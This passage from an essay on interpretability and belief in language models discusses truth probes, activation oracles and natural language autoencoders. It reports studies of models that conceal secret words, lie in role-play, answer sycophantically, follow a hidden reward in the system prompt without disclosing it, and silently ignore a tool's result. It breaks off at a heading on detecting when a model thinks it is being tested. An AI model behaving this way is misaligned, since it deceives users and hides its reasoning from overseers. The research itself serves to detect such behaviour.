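Their objection is sound against anyone who takes the label directly from a picture or a few top examples. But the Argentina case is easy to dismiss, because none of the theories above would give the neurons that content. Argentina doesn't cause the pattern, the pattern doesn't vary with anything about Argentina, and the brain doesn't use the resemblance. The evidence about the bridge is different. The researchers who found the feature showed which inputs activate it, and on an informational or causal theory,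 such facts help determine what it represents. Cappelen and Dever say that interpretability tools don't yet give us any reason to think their discoveries concern content. That is too strong, since the tools do give us a reason if we accept one of these theories. Cappelen and Dever partly concede this when they say that an image might be about snouts because snouts reliably cause it, and that such findings could support conclusions about content when combined with further philosophical argument.

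Researchers can also test the label they give a feature. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responded when a Python program misspelled "right" as "rihgt". It also responded to bugs in two other programming languages and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in English directions for a walk. When they raised the feature's activation on correct code, the model printed an error message. When they lowered it on faulty code, the model gave the output that correct code would have produced. These results rule out "typo" as a label and support "error in code", although the researchers still chose that phrase themselves.

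A researcher could run the same kind of test on the bridge feature by comparing a passage about a café named the Golden Gate Bridge with one that describes the real bridge and never names it. If the feature activated only for the passage with the name, the case that it represents the bridge would be much weaker. Tests like this can distinguish between candidates only if they differ in some input or some effect. They can't distinguish our bridge from the one on the distant planet, or a fact from an opinion that always agrees with it.

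What has to be added to the mechanistic evidence depends on which theory is right:

| Theory | What mechanistic evidence supplies | What must be added |
|---|---|---|
| Informational (Dretske) | How the feature varies with different inputs | How common those inputs are, and a reason to prefer one of the many things it carries information about |
| Causal (Fodor) | Which inputs activate the feature now | How those inputs are connected to the world, and which connections rely on which |
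| Teleosemantic (Millikan, Neander) | What activates the feature and what later layers do with it | What training rewarded, and whether the reward depended on the world |
| Structural | How the features are arranged | Something that ties the arrangement to one subject |
| Shea's | What later layers do with the feature | The task that training established, and the relation that explains success at it |

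Researchers must always add a theory of content to the mechanistic evidence, because no experiment on the network can show that content depends on causes rather than functions. Training history is often the most useful addition, because developers have records of what they rewarded, which nobody has for the toad.

With these additions, the case that the feature refers to the Golden Gate Bridge is fairly good, at least for a model that its developers trained to answer questions accurately. The case that it represents only the bridge is weaker. A single feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in a larger one and eleven in the largest, so how finely the labels divide the subject depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose. Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that a model's contents may not match human concepts at all. "The Golden Gate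 Bridge" may just be the closest English phrase for something that includes the bridge, its surroundings and, to a lesser degree, similar bridges.

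## Testing whether the state is a belief

A state can be about the Eiffel Tower and Rome without being a belief, since a model also has to represent a sentence's content in order to reject it or use it in a story. For a belief, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also look for an internal mark that tags the sentence as true or false (or as more or less probable) and that the model uses to compute its output. Most of the research has looked for a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

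### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein judge whether an internal state is a belief by its accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a state does, the more sense it makes to treat it as a belief. For example, suppose a layer's activations have only two entries. Two researchers propose different truth directions, (1, 1) and (1, 0), and each uses the function $\sigma$ to convert the dot product of their direction and the activation into a probability.

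| Sentence | Activation | Reading along (1, 1) | Reading along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | (2, 2) | 98% | 88% |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. | (−2, −2) | 2% | 12% |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris. | (−2, 2) | 50% | 12% |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome. | (2, −2) | 50% | 88% |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the Colosseum is in Rome. | (1.4, 1) | 92% | 80% |

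Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model succeeds at so much. If it answers nearly every question about landmarks correctly, but the readings for sentences about landmarks are right only half the time, the state can't explain its success. On the first two sentences both directions pass, and (1, 1) looks slightly better. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since misleading training data could give a model beliefs that are reasonable but false. They settled on accuracy because it is much easier to test.

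Coherence requires the readings to obey logic and probability theory, at least roughly, and not to depend on a sentence's phrasing. The readings for a sentence and its negation should add up to 100%. Along (1, 0) they do, but along (1, 1) they add up to 148%, which makes it hard to say what the model believes about the tower. The reading for the conjunction should be no higher than the reading for either part, and no lower than the sum of the two minus 100%. If the sentence about the Colosseum has the same activation as the one about the tower, the conjunction's reading along (1, 0) should be between 76% and 88%, and it is 80%. Along (1, 1) it should be between 96% and 98%, but it is 92%.

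Uniformity requires the same direction, read in the same way, to separate true from false statements across subjects. A direction that does this for landmarks but has to be reversed for arithmetic would fail. The standard matters because researchers can check readings only where they already know the answer, but want to rely on them where they don't. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track truth in a more piecemeal way and still have beliefs in a sense. So a failure of uniformity is evidence against a single representation of truth, but much weaker evidence against belief.

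The use criterion requires the model to rely on the mark as it would on a belief. Subtracting 4 × (1, 0) from the activation for the first sentence gives (−2, 2), and the reading drops from 88% to 12%. The model should then call the sentence false and also stop telling visitors to Paris that they can walk to the tower. If only the verdict on the sentence changes, the state only helps the model label sentences, whereas a belief would also affect its advice to visitors. If nothing changes, the model isn't using the state at all. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is hard to apply in general, because the effects of a belief depend on the believer's goals, and a liar can use true beliefs to deceive people.

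### The first classifiers

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's activations. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that they used two models of about 7 billion weights each, and that they trained the classifier on sentences about five topics and tested it on a sixth. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that the classifier was 71% accurate, compared with 53% for asking the model whether the sentence was true. These results were encouraging for accuracy, and also for uniformity, because the classifier had not been trained on the sixth topic.

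The classifier did badly on coherence. The original sentences were all affirmative, like "Paris is the capital of France". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) added "not" to the sentences. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they let the classifier train on some other negated sentences. It had learned to detect something that went along with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones, like (1, 1) in the table.

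In 2022 Burns and colleagues had tried to find a truth direction from coherence alone, without telling the probe which sentences were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs of statements $x^+$ and $x^-$ that can't both be true or both be false, and looks for a probe $p$ that minimises the average of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalises the probe if its probabilities for the two sentences don't add up to 100%, and the second penalises it for giving both sentences 50%. Since the method doesn't need people to supply the answers, it might reveal what a model believes about questions that people can't answer.

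Many properties other than truth also get a perfect score. Falsehood does, because swapping the two readings in every pair doesn't change a perfect score. Truth in an imaginary world does too, because exactly one sentence of each pair is true there. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed when they negated sentences, and they attributed this to the number of structures that are coherent without being beliefs, such as what most Westerners think. Coherence can therefore rule out some candidates but can't identify a belief among those that remain.

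### Numbers, cities and Spanish words

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) answered the criticism about negation with better data and an intervention. They wrote simple sentences about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and added negations, conjunctions and disjunctions. They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

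To find the relevant activations, they took a prompt that ended by asking about the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The activations that mattered were at the city's name, around the sentence's full stop, and just before the answer. The model seemed to store some assessment of the whole sentence around the full stop.

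In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts correctly classified more than 95% of the sentences about Spanish words, though the two subjects have little in common. The direction separating true from false sentences seemed to depend on model size. In the 13-billion-weight model, "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences had opposite directions, so a probe trained on one kind would get the other backwards. In the largest model, both kinds shared a direction.

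Marks and Tegmark then added a truth direction to the activations of false sentences about Spanish words, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and asked the model to label each sentence TRUE or FALSE. They measured the effect on $D$, the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE:

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, edited}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

If $D$ averages 0.6 for true sentences and −0.6 for false ones, and the edit raises the average for false ones to 0.42, the result is $1.02/1.2 = 0.85$. A result of 1 means that the model treats false sentences exactly as it treats true ones. In the 13-billion-weight model, the result was 0.85 for edits from false to true and 0.97 for edits from true to false. These edits used a direction learned from sentences about cities, calculated as the average activation for true sentences minus the average for false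 ones. A direction found by logistic regression on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe were about equally good at classifying the Spanish sentences. So how well a direction separates true sentences from false ones is weak evidence of how much the model uses it.

This evidence of use has two weaknesses. First, the model only had to label sentences, which is the narrow kind of use that falls short of belief. Second, Marks and Tegmark also got 0.70 and 0.54 with a direction learned by contrasting probable with improbable last words in text that has no truth value. They suggest that this direction worked because true sentences about Spanish words are nearly always more probable than false ones. Repeating the experiment on negated sentences, where the false ones tend to be more probable, would show whether the model relies on truth or probability.

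### Why "not" causes trouble

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures on negated sentences. They approximated each activation by

$$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both cases. The other direction, $t_P$, does so only for affirmative statements, and points the opposite way for negated ones. The invented activations in the table have this structure, with $t_G = (2, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$.

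A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell the two apart and learns roughly their sum. If they are at right angles, and we leave out $\mu$, the score it gives a statement is

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(\tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P) = \tau\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 + p\,\lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

The bracket is always positive for affirmative statements, so the probe classifies them correctly. For negated statements, the bracket is the difference between the two squared lengths. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe misclassifies every negated statement, and if the lengths are equal, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones.

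Bürger and colleagues found both directions in several models with between 7 and 27 billion weights. A classifier built on $t_G$ had an accuracy of about 94% on topics it hadn't seen, compared with an average of 85% for probes found by Burns's method. It also worked on conjunctions and on German sentences. Bürger and colleagues then had LLaMA3-8B play roles such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. Their classifier, trained only on plain factual sentences, correctly sorted 94% of the 104 replies that were clearly lies or clearly truthful.

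Bürger and colleagues had looked at only one layer of each model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined every layer of a similar model, Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had measured, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$. As the formula predicts, probes trained on affirmative sentences mislabelled nearly all the negated ones in layers 4 to 10 and classified them well in the middle layers. The two-dimensional structure is therefore a stage in the computation. In the early layers, the model may represent only how closely "Paris" and "France" are associated, as Marks and Tegmark had suggested, without yet taking the "not" into account.

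### How far a truth direction reaches

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models are more coherent, in that they represent truth more consistently across negation. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that uniformity is limited, because a probe's performance depends on how closely a sentence resembles those the probe was trained on.

Poulis and colleagues made sentences harder to check without requiring new facts. Checking "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" takes the same geographic knowledge as checking a separate sentence about each city, but it also takes counting. They measured how often a probe rated a true sentence above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. On five-city lists, a probe trained on lists of that length scored 0.82, while one trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57. The model had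 some information about whether the longer sentences were true, but the direction that worked for short lists captured little of it.

This is less damaging than it looks, because a person who has just read that sentence may not have counted either, and until she does, she has no belief about it to detect. The effect of instructions fits this reading. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence, probes trained on two-step arithmetic separated true from false facts almost perfectly. Without the question, they had done poorly. But for simple facts, the direction learned with the question was nearly perpendicular to the one learned without it, so a direction learned under one prompt may not work under another. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters.

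Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and descriptions of ethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes failed, scoring about 0.55, on what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying, where the model gives one answer when asked the question alone and switches to the user's answer when the user claims expertise and disagrees.

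Ying and colleagues assume that the model still believes its original answer. But the user in these prompts may say that she has a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley, and a person who defers to an expert has changed their mind and isn't lying. If the model also changed its mind, a good probe for belief shouldn't classify its new answer as a lie. To test whether the model changed its mind or lied, a researcher could ask it afterwards to use the answer in a calculation that the user will never see.

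When they trained a single probe on all their data, including the sycophantic answers, it did well on all of it. They conclude that general and specialised truth directions exist side by side, and that earlier researchers who found only one or the other could all be right. They then tested whether a smaller model, Llama 8B, uses these directions when answering 1,024 factual questions. Pushing activations along the specialised directions raised the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by about 5% on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered them by about 7%.

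The direction that did best on uniformity therefore failed the test of use, while the directions that passed had modest effects and were not uniform. Friedman and Duede (2026) remark in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a model with a largely unused truth direction would have a mind very different from ours. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of specialised ones, which a probe can use but the model doesn't. They also point out that their general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which may be why it did harm. Marks and Tegmark's directions carried over from statements about cities to statements about Spanish words in an intervention, so uniformity and use may conflict less for plain factual statements.

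### Over a conversation

Herrmann and Levinstein left open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, show why this matters. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions paired with each possible answer, and trained a probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe's readings also reversed, so it may have detected only which answer was appropriate. They retrained the probe on examples that included opposite day, to find a direction that still tracked the facts.

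That probe did no better in longer conversations. In one scripted conversation, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. By the end, the probe classed the wrong answers about chakras as factual and the right ones as non-factual, while its readings for basic science hardly changed. Likewise, the model itself got 78% of the questions about chakras right before the conversation and none afterwards, but still got 95% of the general questions right. Another such conversation, about whether the model is conscious, had a similar effect, although it is harder to say which answers are factual.

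Other results make it unlikely that the model had changed its mind. Lampinen and colleagues had a large model write a dialogue in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. When they ran Gemma on it, the readings switched back and forth as the model took each side, whereas people don't change their minds every time they speak. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies undid much of the shift. A conversation in which the user asked for a story and got one about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, so the model doesn't simply mark as true whatever it has read. Lampinen and colleagues think that the readings depend on the role the model is playing.

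The shifts were clear in the models with 12 and 27 billion weights but not in the one with 4 billion. Larger models seem to have more coherent truth directions and to adapt them more readily to the conversation. The conversation also changed the effect of interventions. Intervening on a direction that made the model more inclined to answer "yes" in an empty conversation made it more inclined to answer "no" after the conversation about chakras, though not after the one about consciousness. Whether a direction passes the test of use can therefore depend on what was said earlier.

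We would expect a belief to be somewhat sensitive to context. If a prompt supplies new evidence, the reading should change. The conversation about chakras supplied no new evidence, so even if the readings there measure beliefs, those beliefs changed for a bad reason.

### What else the probe might be tracking

Researchers can train a truth probe only on sentences whose truth is settled, and in such sentences many other properties correlate with truth. The easiest of these to rule out is the probability of the text. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but after "The city of Paris is not in", a model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish probable from improbable text, and these did worse than chance on sets of sentences like this, while their truth probes did well. Text probability therefore doesn't explain how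 the truth probes classify sentences, at least in their larger models. The result doesn't show whether the models themselves use the represented property as truth or as probability.

It is harder to rule out that the direction tracks what is commonly believed rather than what is true. Marks and Tegmark say that they can't separate the two with their data, since they chose only uncontroversial statements. Testing popular misconceptions would help. If a capable model denies that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a truth direction should give "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" a low reading and "Many people think that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" a high one. Even then, the direction might track what educated people believe. Private facts avoid this problem because almost nobody has a belief about them. If a prompt says that Maria has hidden her keys in a teapot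 and told nobody, then "Maria's keys are in the teapot" is true in that setting, but hardly anyone believes it.

Lampinen's results support another reading, on which the direction tracks what the current character would say. Training might produce such a direction because it helps the model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts, and much later came to separate true from false along a direction, because doing so helped it predict the statements that followed. In a case like this, classifying a statement as false helps prediction mainly because more falsehoods are likely to follow. A model that learns this could easily come to represent what sort of speaker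 is producing the text.

Asking a model to play a liar can test whether a truth direction tracks the model's beliefs or what its character would say. A researcher could tell the model to play someone who wants to mislead tourists, then move its activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" towards false. If the direction tracks belief, the liar should become more willing to send tourists to Paris, because the model would now believe that the tower is somewhere else. An honest guide should become less willing. If the direction tracks what the character would say, the same edit should make both less willing. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a truth direction, but it needs only the methods that Marks and Tegmark already used.

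Friedman and Duede suggest that a model might accept claims without believing them, a possibility that the four standards don't exclude. Acceptance, a notion they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman, means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, someone planning building work may budget for the highest estimate while expecting to pay less. The claims she accepts fit together reasonably well, can concern any subject and guide her decisions, so a state of acceptance could do well on coherence, uniformity and use. It could even do well on accuracy, if the claims worth acting on are mostly true.

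According to Friedman and Duede, belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one practical situation to the next, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Suppose a waiter says that a soup contains no nuts, and a model has to advise either a diner who dislikes nuts or one with a severe nut allergy. The evidence is the same in both cases. If the reading for "The soup contains no nuts" is 90% for both diners and the allergy changes only the advice, the state behaves like a belief. If the reading falls to 40% for the diner with the allergy, the state behaves like acceptance. The researcher should also add evidence, such as a recipe that lists ground almonds, and check that the reading falls in both cases.

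Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough for this test, which is part of their case for starting from behaviour. That may be too pessimistic, because the probe would only have to give comparable readings of one sentence in two situations. But a probe trained in one context may not work in another, so a changed reading could mean that the direction had moved rather than that the model's attitude had changed. A researcher would have to check the probe on unrelated facts in each situation, as Lampinen and colleagues did with basic science.

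Some indirect evidence counts against acceptance. When Smolin and Wilder changed how bad a wrong decision about kidney patients would be, a single estimate per patient still explained most of the best models' behavior. An attitude that shifted with the stakes would have produced a different pattern. But this evidence concerns the models' answers, not any state inside them.

Even if a probe's reading changed with context, that wouldn't show that the state was acceptance rather than belief. Some philosophers think that human beliefs are fragmented, so that a person can believe one thing at work and another at home, and act on each belief in its own setting. Friedman and Duede mention this view as a further difficulty for probes. On this view, the model that took both sides of the argument about consciousness could have had two sets of beliefs, provided that each set responded to evidence while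 it was active.

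## Translating activations into sentences about what a model thinks

A truth probe gives a reading for a sentence that the researcher supplies, so it can't reveal a belief that nobody thought to ask about. Chalmers's thought logging, which would list a system's attitudes as they come and go, would remove this limit. His own example is a chess program that has the goal of winning, is 80% sure that a certain queen move will win, and therefore makes that move its next goal. If a chatbot's user is staying in Rome and asks whether she can walk to the Eiffel Tower, the log might read:

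| Attitude | Proposition | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | The user's hotel is in Rome. | 0.97 |
| Judgement | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | 0.99 |
| Judgement | The user thinks that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. | 0.80 |
| Goal | The user finds out where the tower is. | |
| Action | I write "No". | |

A list of active concepts would contain only *hotel*, *Eiffel Tower*, *Rome*, *Paris* and *user*. To turn that list into the log, a researcher has to bind the concepts into propositions by working out which thing is in which city. She also has to identify the attitude attached to each proposition. The model represents the tower as being in Rome only as something the user thinks, and a logger that missed this would wrongly attribute that false belief to the model.

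No log could be complete, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests listing only active judgements, or letting researchers search for entries that meet some criterion. He would also like the log to show the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

### Finding a fact and changing it

The 2022 experiments by Meng and colleagues, which restored a model's corrupted activations piece by piece until it again placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, were an early attempt to locate a whole proposition. This method, causal tracing, scores each activation by how much of the answer it brings back:

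$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Paris})$$

If corrupting the tower's name cuts the probability of "Paris" from 90% to 5%, and restoring one middle-layer activation raises it to 50%, the effect of restoring that activation is 45 percentage points. As Chalmers points out, this method relies almost entirely on a state's effect on the output, and hardly at all on what the state carries information about.

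Some simple algebra shows what can go wrong when researchers then edit the fact. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input $k$, the vector for "The Eiffel Tower", by a matrix of weights $W$. To make the layer produce a new output $v'$ that leads to "Rome", the researcher can use

$$W' = W + \frac{(v' - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k\cdot k}$$

After the edit, $W'k = v'$, while any input perpendicular to $k$ produces the same output as before. This would explain why such edits are fragile. "Rome has a tower called" gives the layer a different input, so the edit may hardly affect it, and an edit made with the word "cheese" can fail to change the output for "fromage".

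Makelov and colleagues' results on patching imply that the formula can also work on a layer that never stored the tower's location. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing does not indicate which layer is best to edit.

Even without these problems, causal tracing would be a poor thought logger because it handles one fact at a time, needs many runs for each, and currently covers only belief or knowledge.

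### Binding a name to a country

Feng and colleagues (2024), whose work Chalmers describes, come closer to reading propositions off the activations. Suppose a model reads that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Peru. One probe finds the names in the activations and another finds the countries. A third matches each name to its country using a small part of the activation space, the binding subspace, where the vectors for things that belong together have similar values.

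For example, the parts of the vectors in this subspace might be (1, 0) for Greg, (0, 1) for Maria, (0.9, 0.1) for Italy and (0.1, 0.8) for Peru. Greg's dot product is 0.9 with Italy and 0.1 with Peru. Maria's is 0.1 with Italy and 0.8 with Peru. The method's output is therefore that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Peru.

This method avoids the need for a separate probe for each proposition, whereas ordinary probing would need 5,000 probes to cover where each of 100 people lives among 50 countries. But somebody still has to choose the categories, and the method assumes that each person lives in the country paired with them. If the text said that Greg had left Italy, or that Maria only dreamed of Peru, the probes might still pair Greg with Italy and Maria with Peru. They also don't show whether the model takes the text as fact or fiction.

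Chalmers calls the method suggestive but highly regimented. He thinks researchers might combine binding probes with sparse autoencoders, which find concepts without labels.

### Asking a second model

Researchers have since tried a more direct approach: having a second language model read the activations and describe them in ordinary sentences. In LatentQA, a method by Pan and colleagues, researchers use a hidden instruction to give the first model a trait, such as talking like a pirate. They record its activations during a conversation and train the second model to answer questions about them, such as what tone the assistant is using. They know the right answers because they know the instruction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that another language model writes both the instructions and the questions, and lists generalization to new cases as a limitation of the learned translation.

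Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training by adding yes-or-no questions about texts, including whether a statement was true, and by having the second model predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. The full training set had about a million examples. They call the resulting models activation oracles.

They then tested the oracles on 20 models, each trained to help users guess a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On a task where the model secretly followed coded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, against 52% for the best earlier method of that kind.

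A third test used facts about invented people, which the researchers had trained into a model's weights. The prompt was only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to name her favourite food or board game. Oracles for three open models got about 14% right, compared with 5% for models without the special training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The answers weren't in the prompt, so the oracles must have got some of them from what the model had learned.

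The low scores may be only partly due to the oracles' errors. The open models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, but were close to chance when the same questions were asked in yes-or-no form. A model like that doesn't clearly believe that Maria likes pizza, and a correct log might not list that belief. But Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracles often give wrong answers, and usually give an answer even when they have little evidence for it.

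### Whose knowledge is it?

An oracle is a language model that has learned facts of its own. Suppose it reads activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" and reports that the model is thinking of Paris. It might have decoded Paris from the activations, or decoded only the words "Eiffel Tower" and supplied the city itself.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with questions like those earlier researchers had used to show that such methods work, such as which currency a country uses. A model trained by Pan's method averaged 64% when it read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. An ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the original text also averaged 64%. With a Ministral model, the scores were 61% with the activations and 68% with only the text, so access to the activations gave no advantage.

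They also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. When they passed its reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama, the average was again 64%. An oracle could therefore pass such tests by recovering the prompt and answering from general knowledge. In further experiments, where the two models had learned different facts, the descriptions often reflected what the describing model had learned.

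The secret words and invented biographies are better tests because the answers aren't in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists recovery of the surrounding text as one of the main obstacles to evaluating oracles. It also reports problems with Pan's data, and some improvement from better conversations and from activations at several layers.

A researcher can check whether the oracle is guessing in a particular case by asking the same question about activations from an unrelated prompt. If the oracle still outputs "Paris", its answer came from the question. This test misses an oracle that reads only "Eiffel Tower" from the activations and fills in the city from its own training. Detecting that requires a case where the two models have learned different locations for the tower. If the model being studied has learned that the tower is in Rome and the oracle hasn't,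 only "Rome" correctly describes what the studied model represents, even though the tower is actually in Paris.

### From an activation to text and back

The usual difficulty in training such a system is that nobody knows the right answer for most activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid it by training two models together. The describer $D$ turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the text and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the describer for texts that make the error small:

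$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z = D(h)$$

The reported score is the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Both models start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on Claude's summaries of ordinary texts. This brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

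Nobody asks the describer a question, so its descriptions can mention something the researchers hadn't considered. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that, well before it replied, the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

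In another case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. When a user asked the model to solve the sum with the tool, it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions of its activations, the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. A separate method that traces the influence of individual features supported the same explanation. This agreement is stronger evidence than a plausible description alone, because the second method doesn't rely on a language model, which can invent a good story.

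The descriptions also contain many falsehoods. For text about a historical dynasty, they might name a king whom the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a forum post from a 2026 research training programme, reports that for Opus 4.6, claims about a text's theme were right 64% of the time, claims about particular people or things 28%, and claims about details 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

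These percentages are for claims that a reader can check against the text. Nobody has a comparable figure for claims about what the model is thinking, which a thought log would have to contain.

### What a good reconstruction shows

It is tempting to think that a description must be accurate if another model can rebuild the activation from it. But suppose that the describer wrote "Rome" whenever it would have written "Paris", and the reverse, and that the reconstructor swapped the words back before reading. If $\pi$ is the swap, the error is

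$$\lVert h - R(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z)))\rVert^2 = \lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

so the score is the same, although half the log is now about the wrong city. The same holds for any code the two models might share. What keeps the words close to their ordinary meanings is the models' starting point and a penalty for drifting away from it.

The forum post tested how much the starting point matters by training two autoencoders on the activations of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Claude wrote the starting guesses about what a model reading each text would be thinking, making them sensible for the first autoencoder and related to the text but false for the second. After training, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, even though 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible, meaning false of the text.

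Even the normally trained version did badly on this measure. Before the main training, 21% of its claims were plausible, and afterwards only 7.6% were, while the reconstruction kept improving. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 has a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, but gives much more accurate descriptions. One reason may be that a single good phrase accounts for most of the reconstruction score. Descriptions usually end by quoting the last token of the text, and an autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each description reached 0.67.

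Reconstruction does exclude some errors. When the team had Claude end every guess with a call for the destruction of Carthage, training removed the sentence in fewer than 100 rounds, because a sentence that is always the same doesn't help reconstruct the activation. The team used one small, dated model and a fifth of the original training data, so the numbers may be better with other models or more data, but the argument about codes doesn't depend on the size of the model. A high score shows that the text as a whole carries information about the activation, but not which sentences carry it or whether they mean what they normally would.

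### Editing the description

A stricter test is to change the description and see whether the model changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the end of the line, the description already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the description so that it mentioned a mouse, a house and cheese instead, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. With $z'$ as the edited text, they pushed the activation along the difference:

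$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = R(z') - R(z)$$

With a strong enough push $\alpha$, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time and produced some odd lines. It may have only made "mouse" more likely, without changing a plan.

Their second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at one token, then shifted the activation to reflect that edit. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random shift. The edit left "odd" and "even" unchanged in the description, so it seems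 to have affected something earlier than the choice of number. They conclude that the description captures the model's belief about what earns a reward.

This result is the best evidence so far that a generated sentence can describe a proposition the model uses. It doesn't quite establish that the model holds the belief, because the intervention might instead make the model care less about rewards, and a model that ignored the reward would also do as the user asked. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by having the user ask for any number. The model should prefer odd numbers if it now believes that even ones bring a penalty, but it should have no particular reason to if it has only stopped caring about rewards. The model's answers to the original prompt are also brittle, so the result needs repeating in other settings.

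### Does the model think it is being tested?

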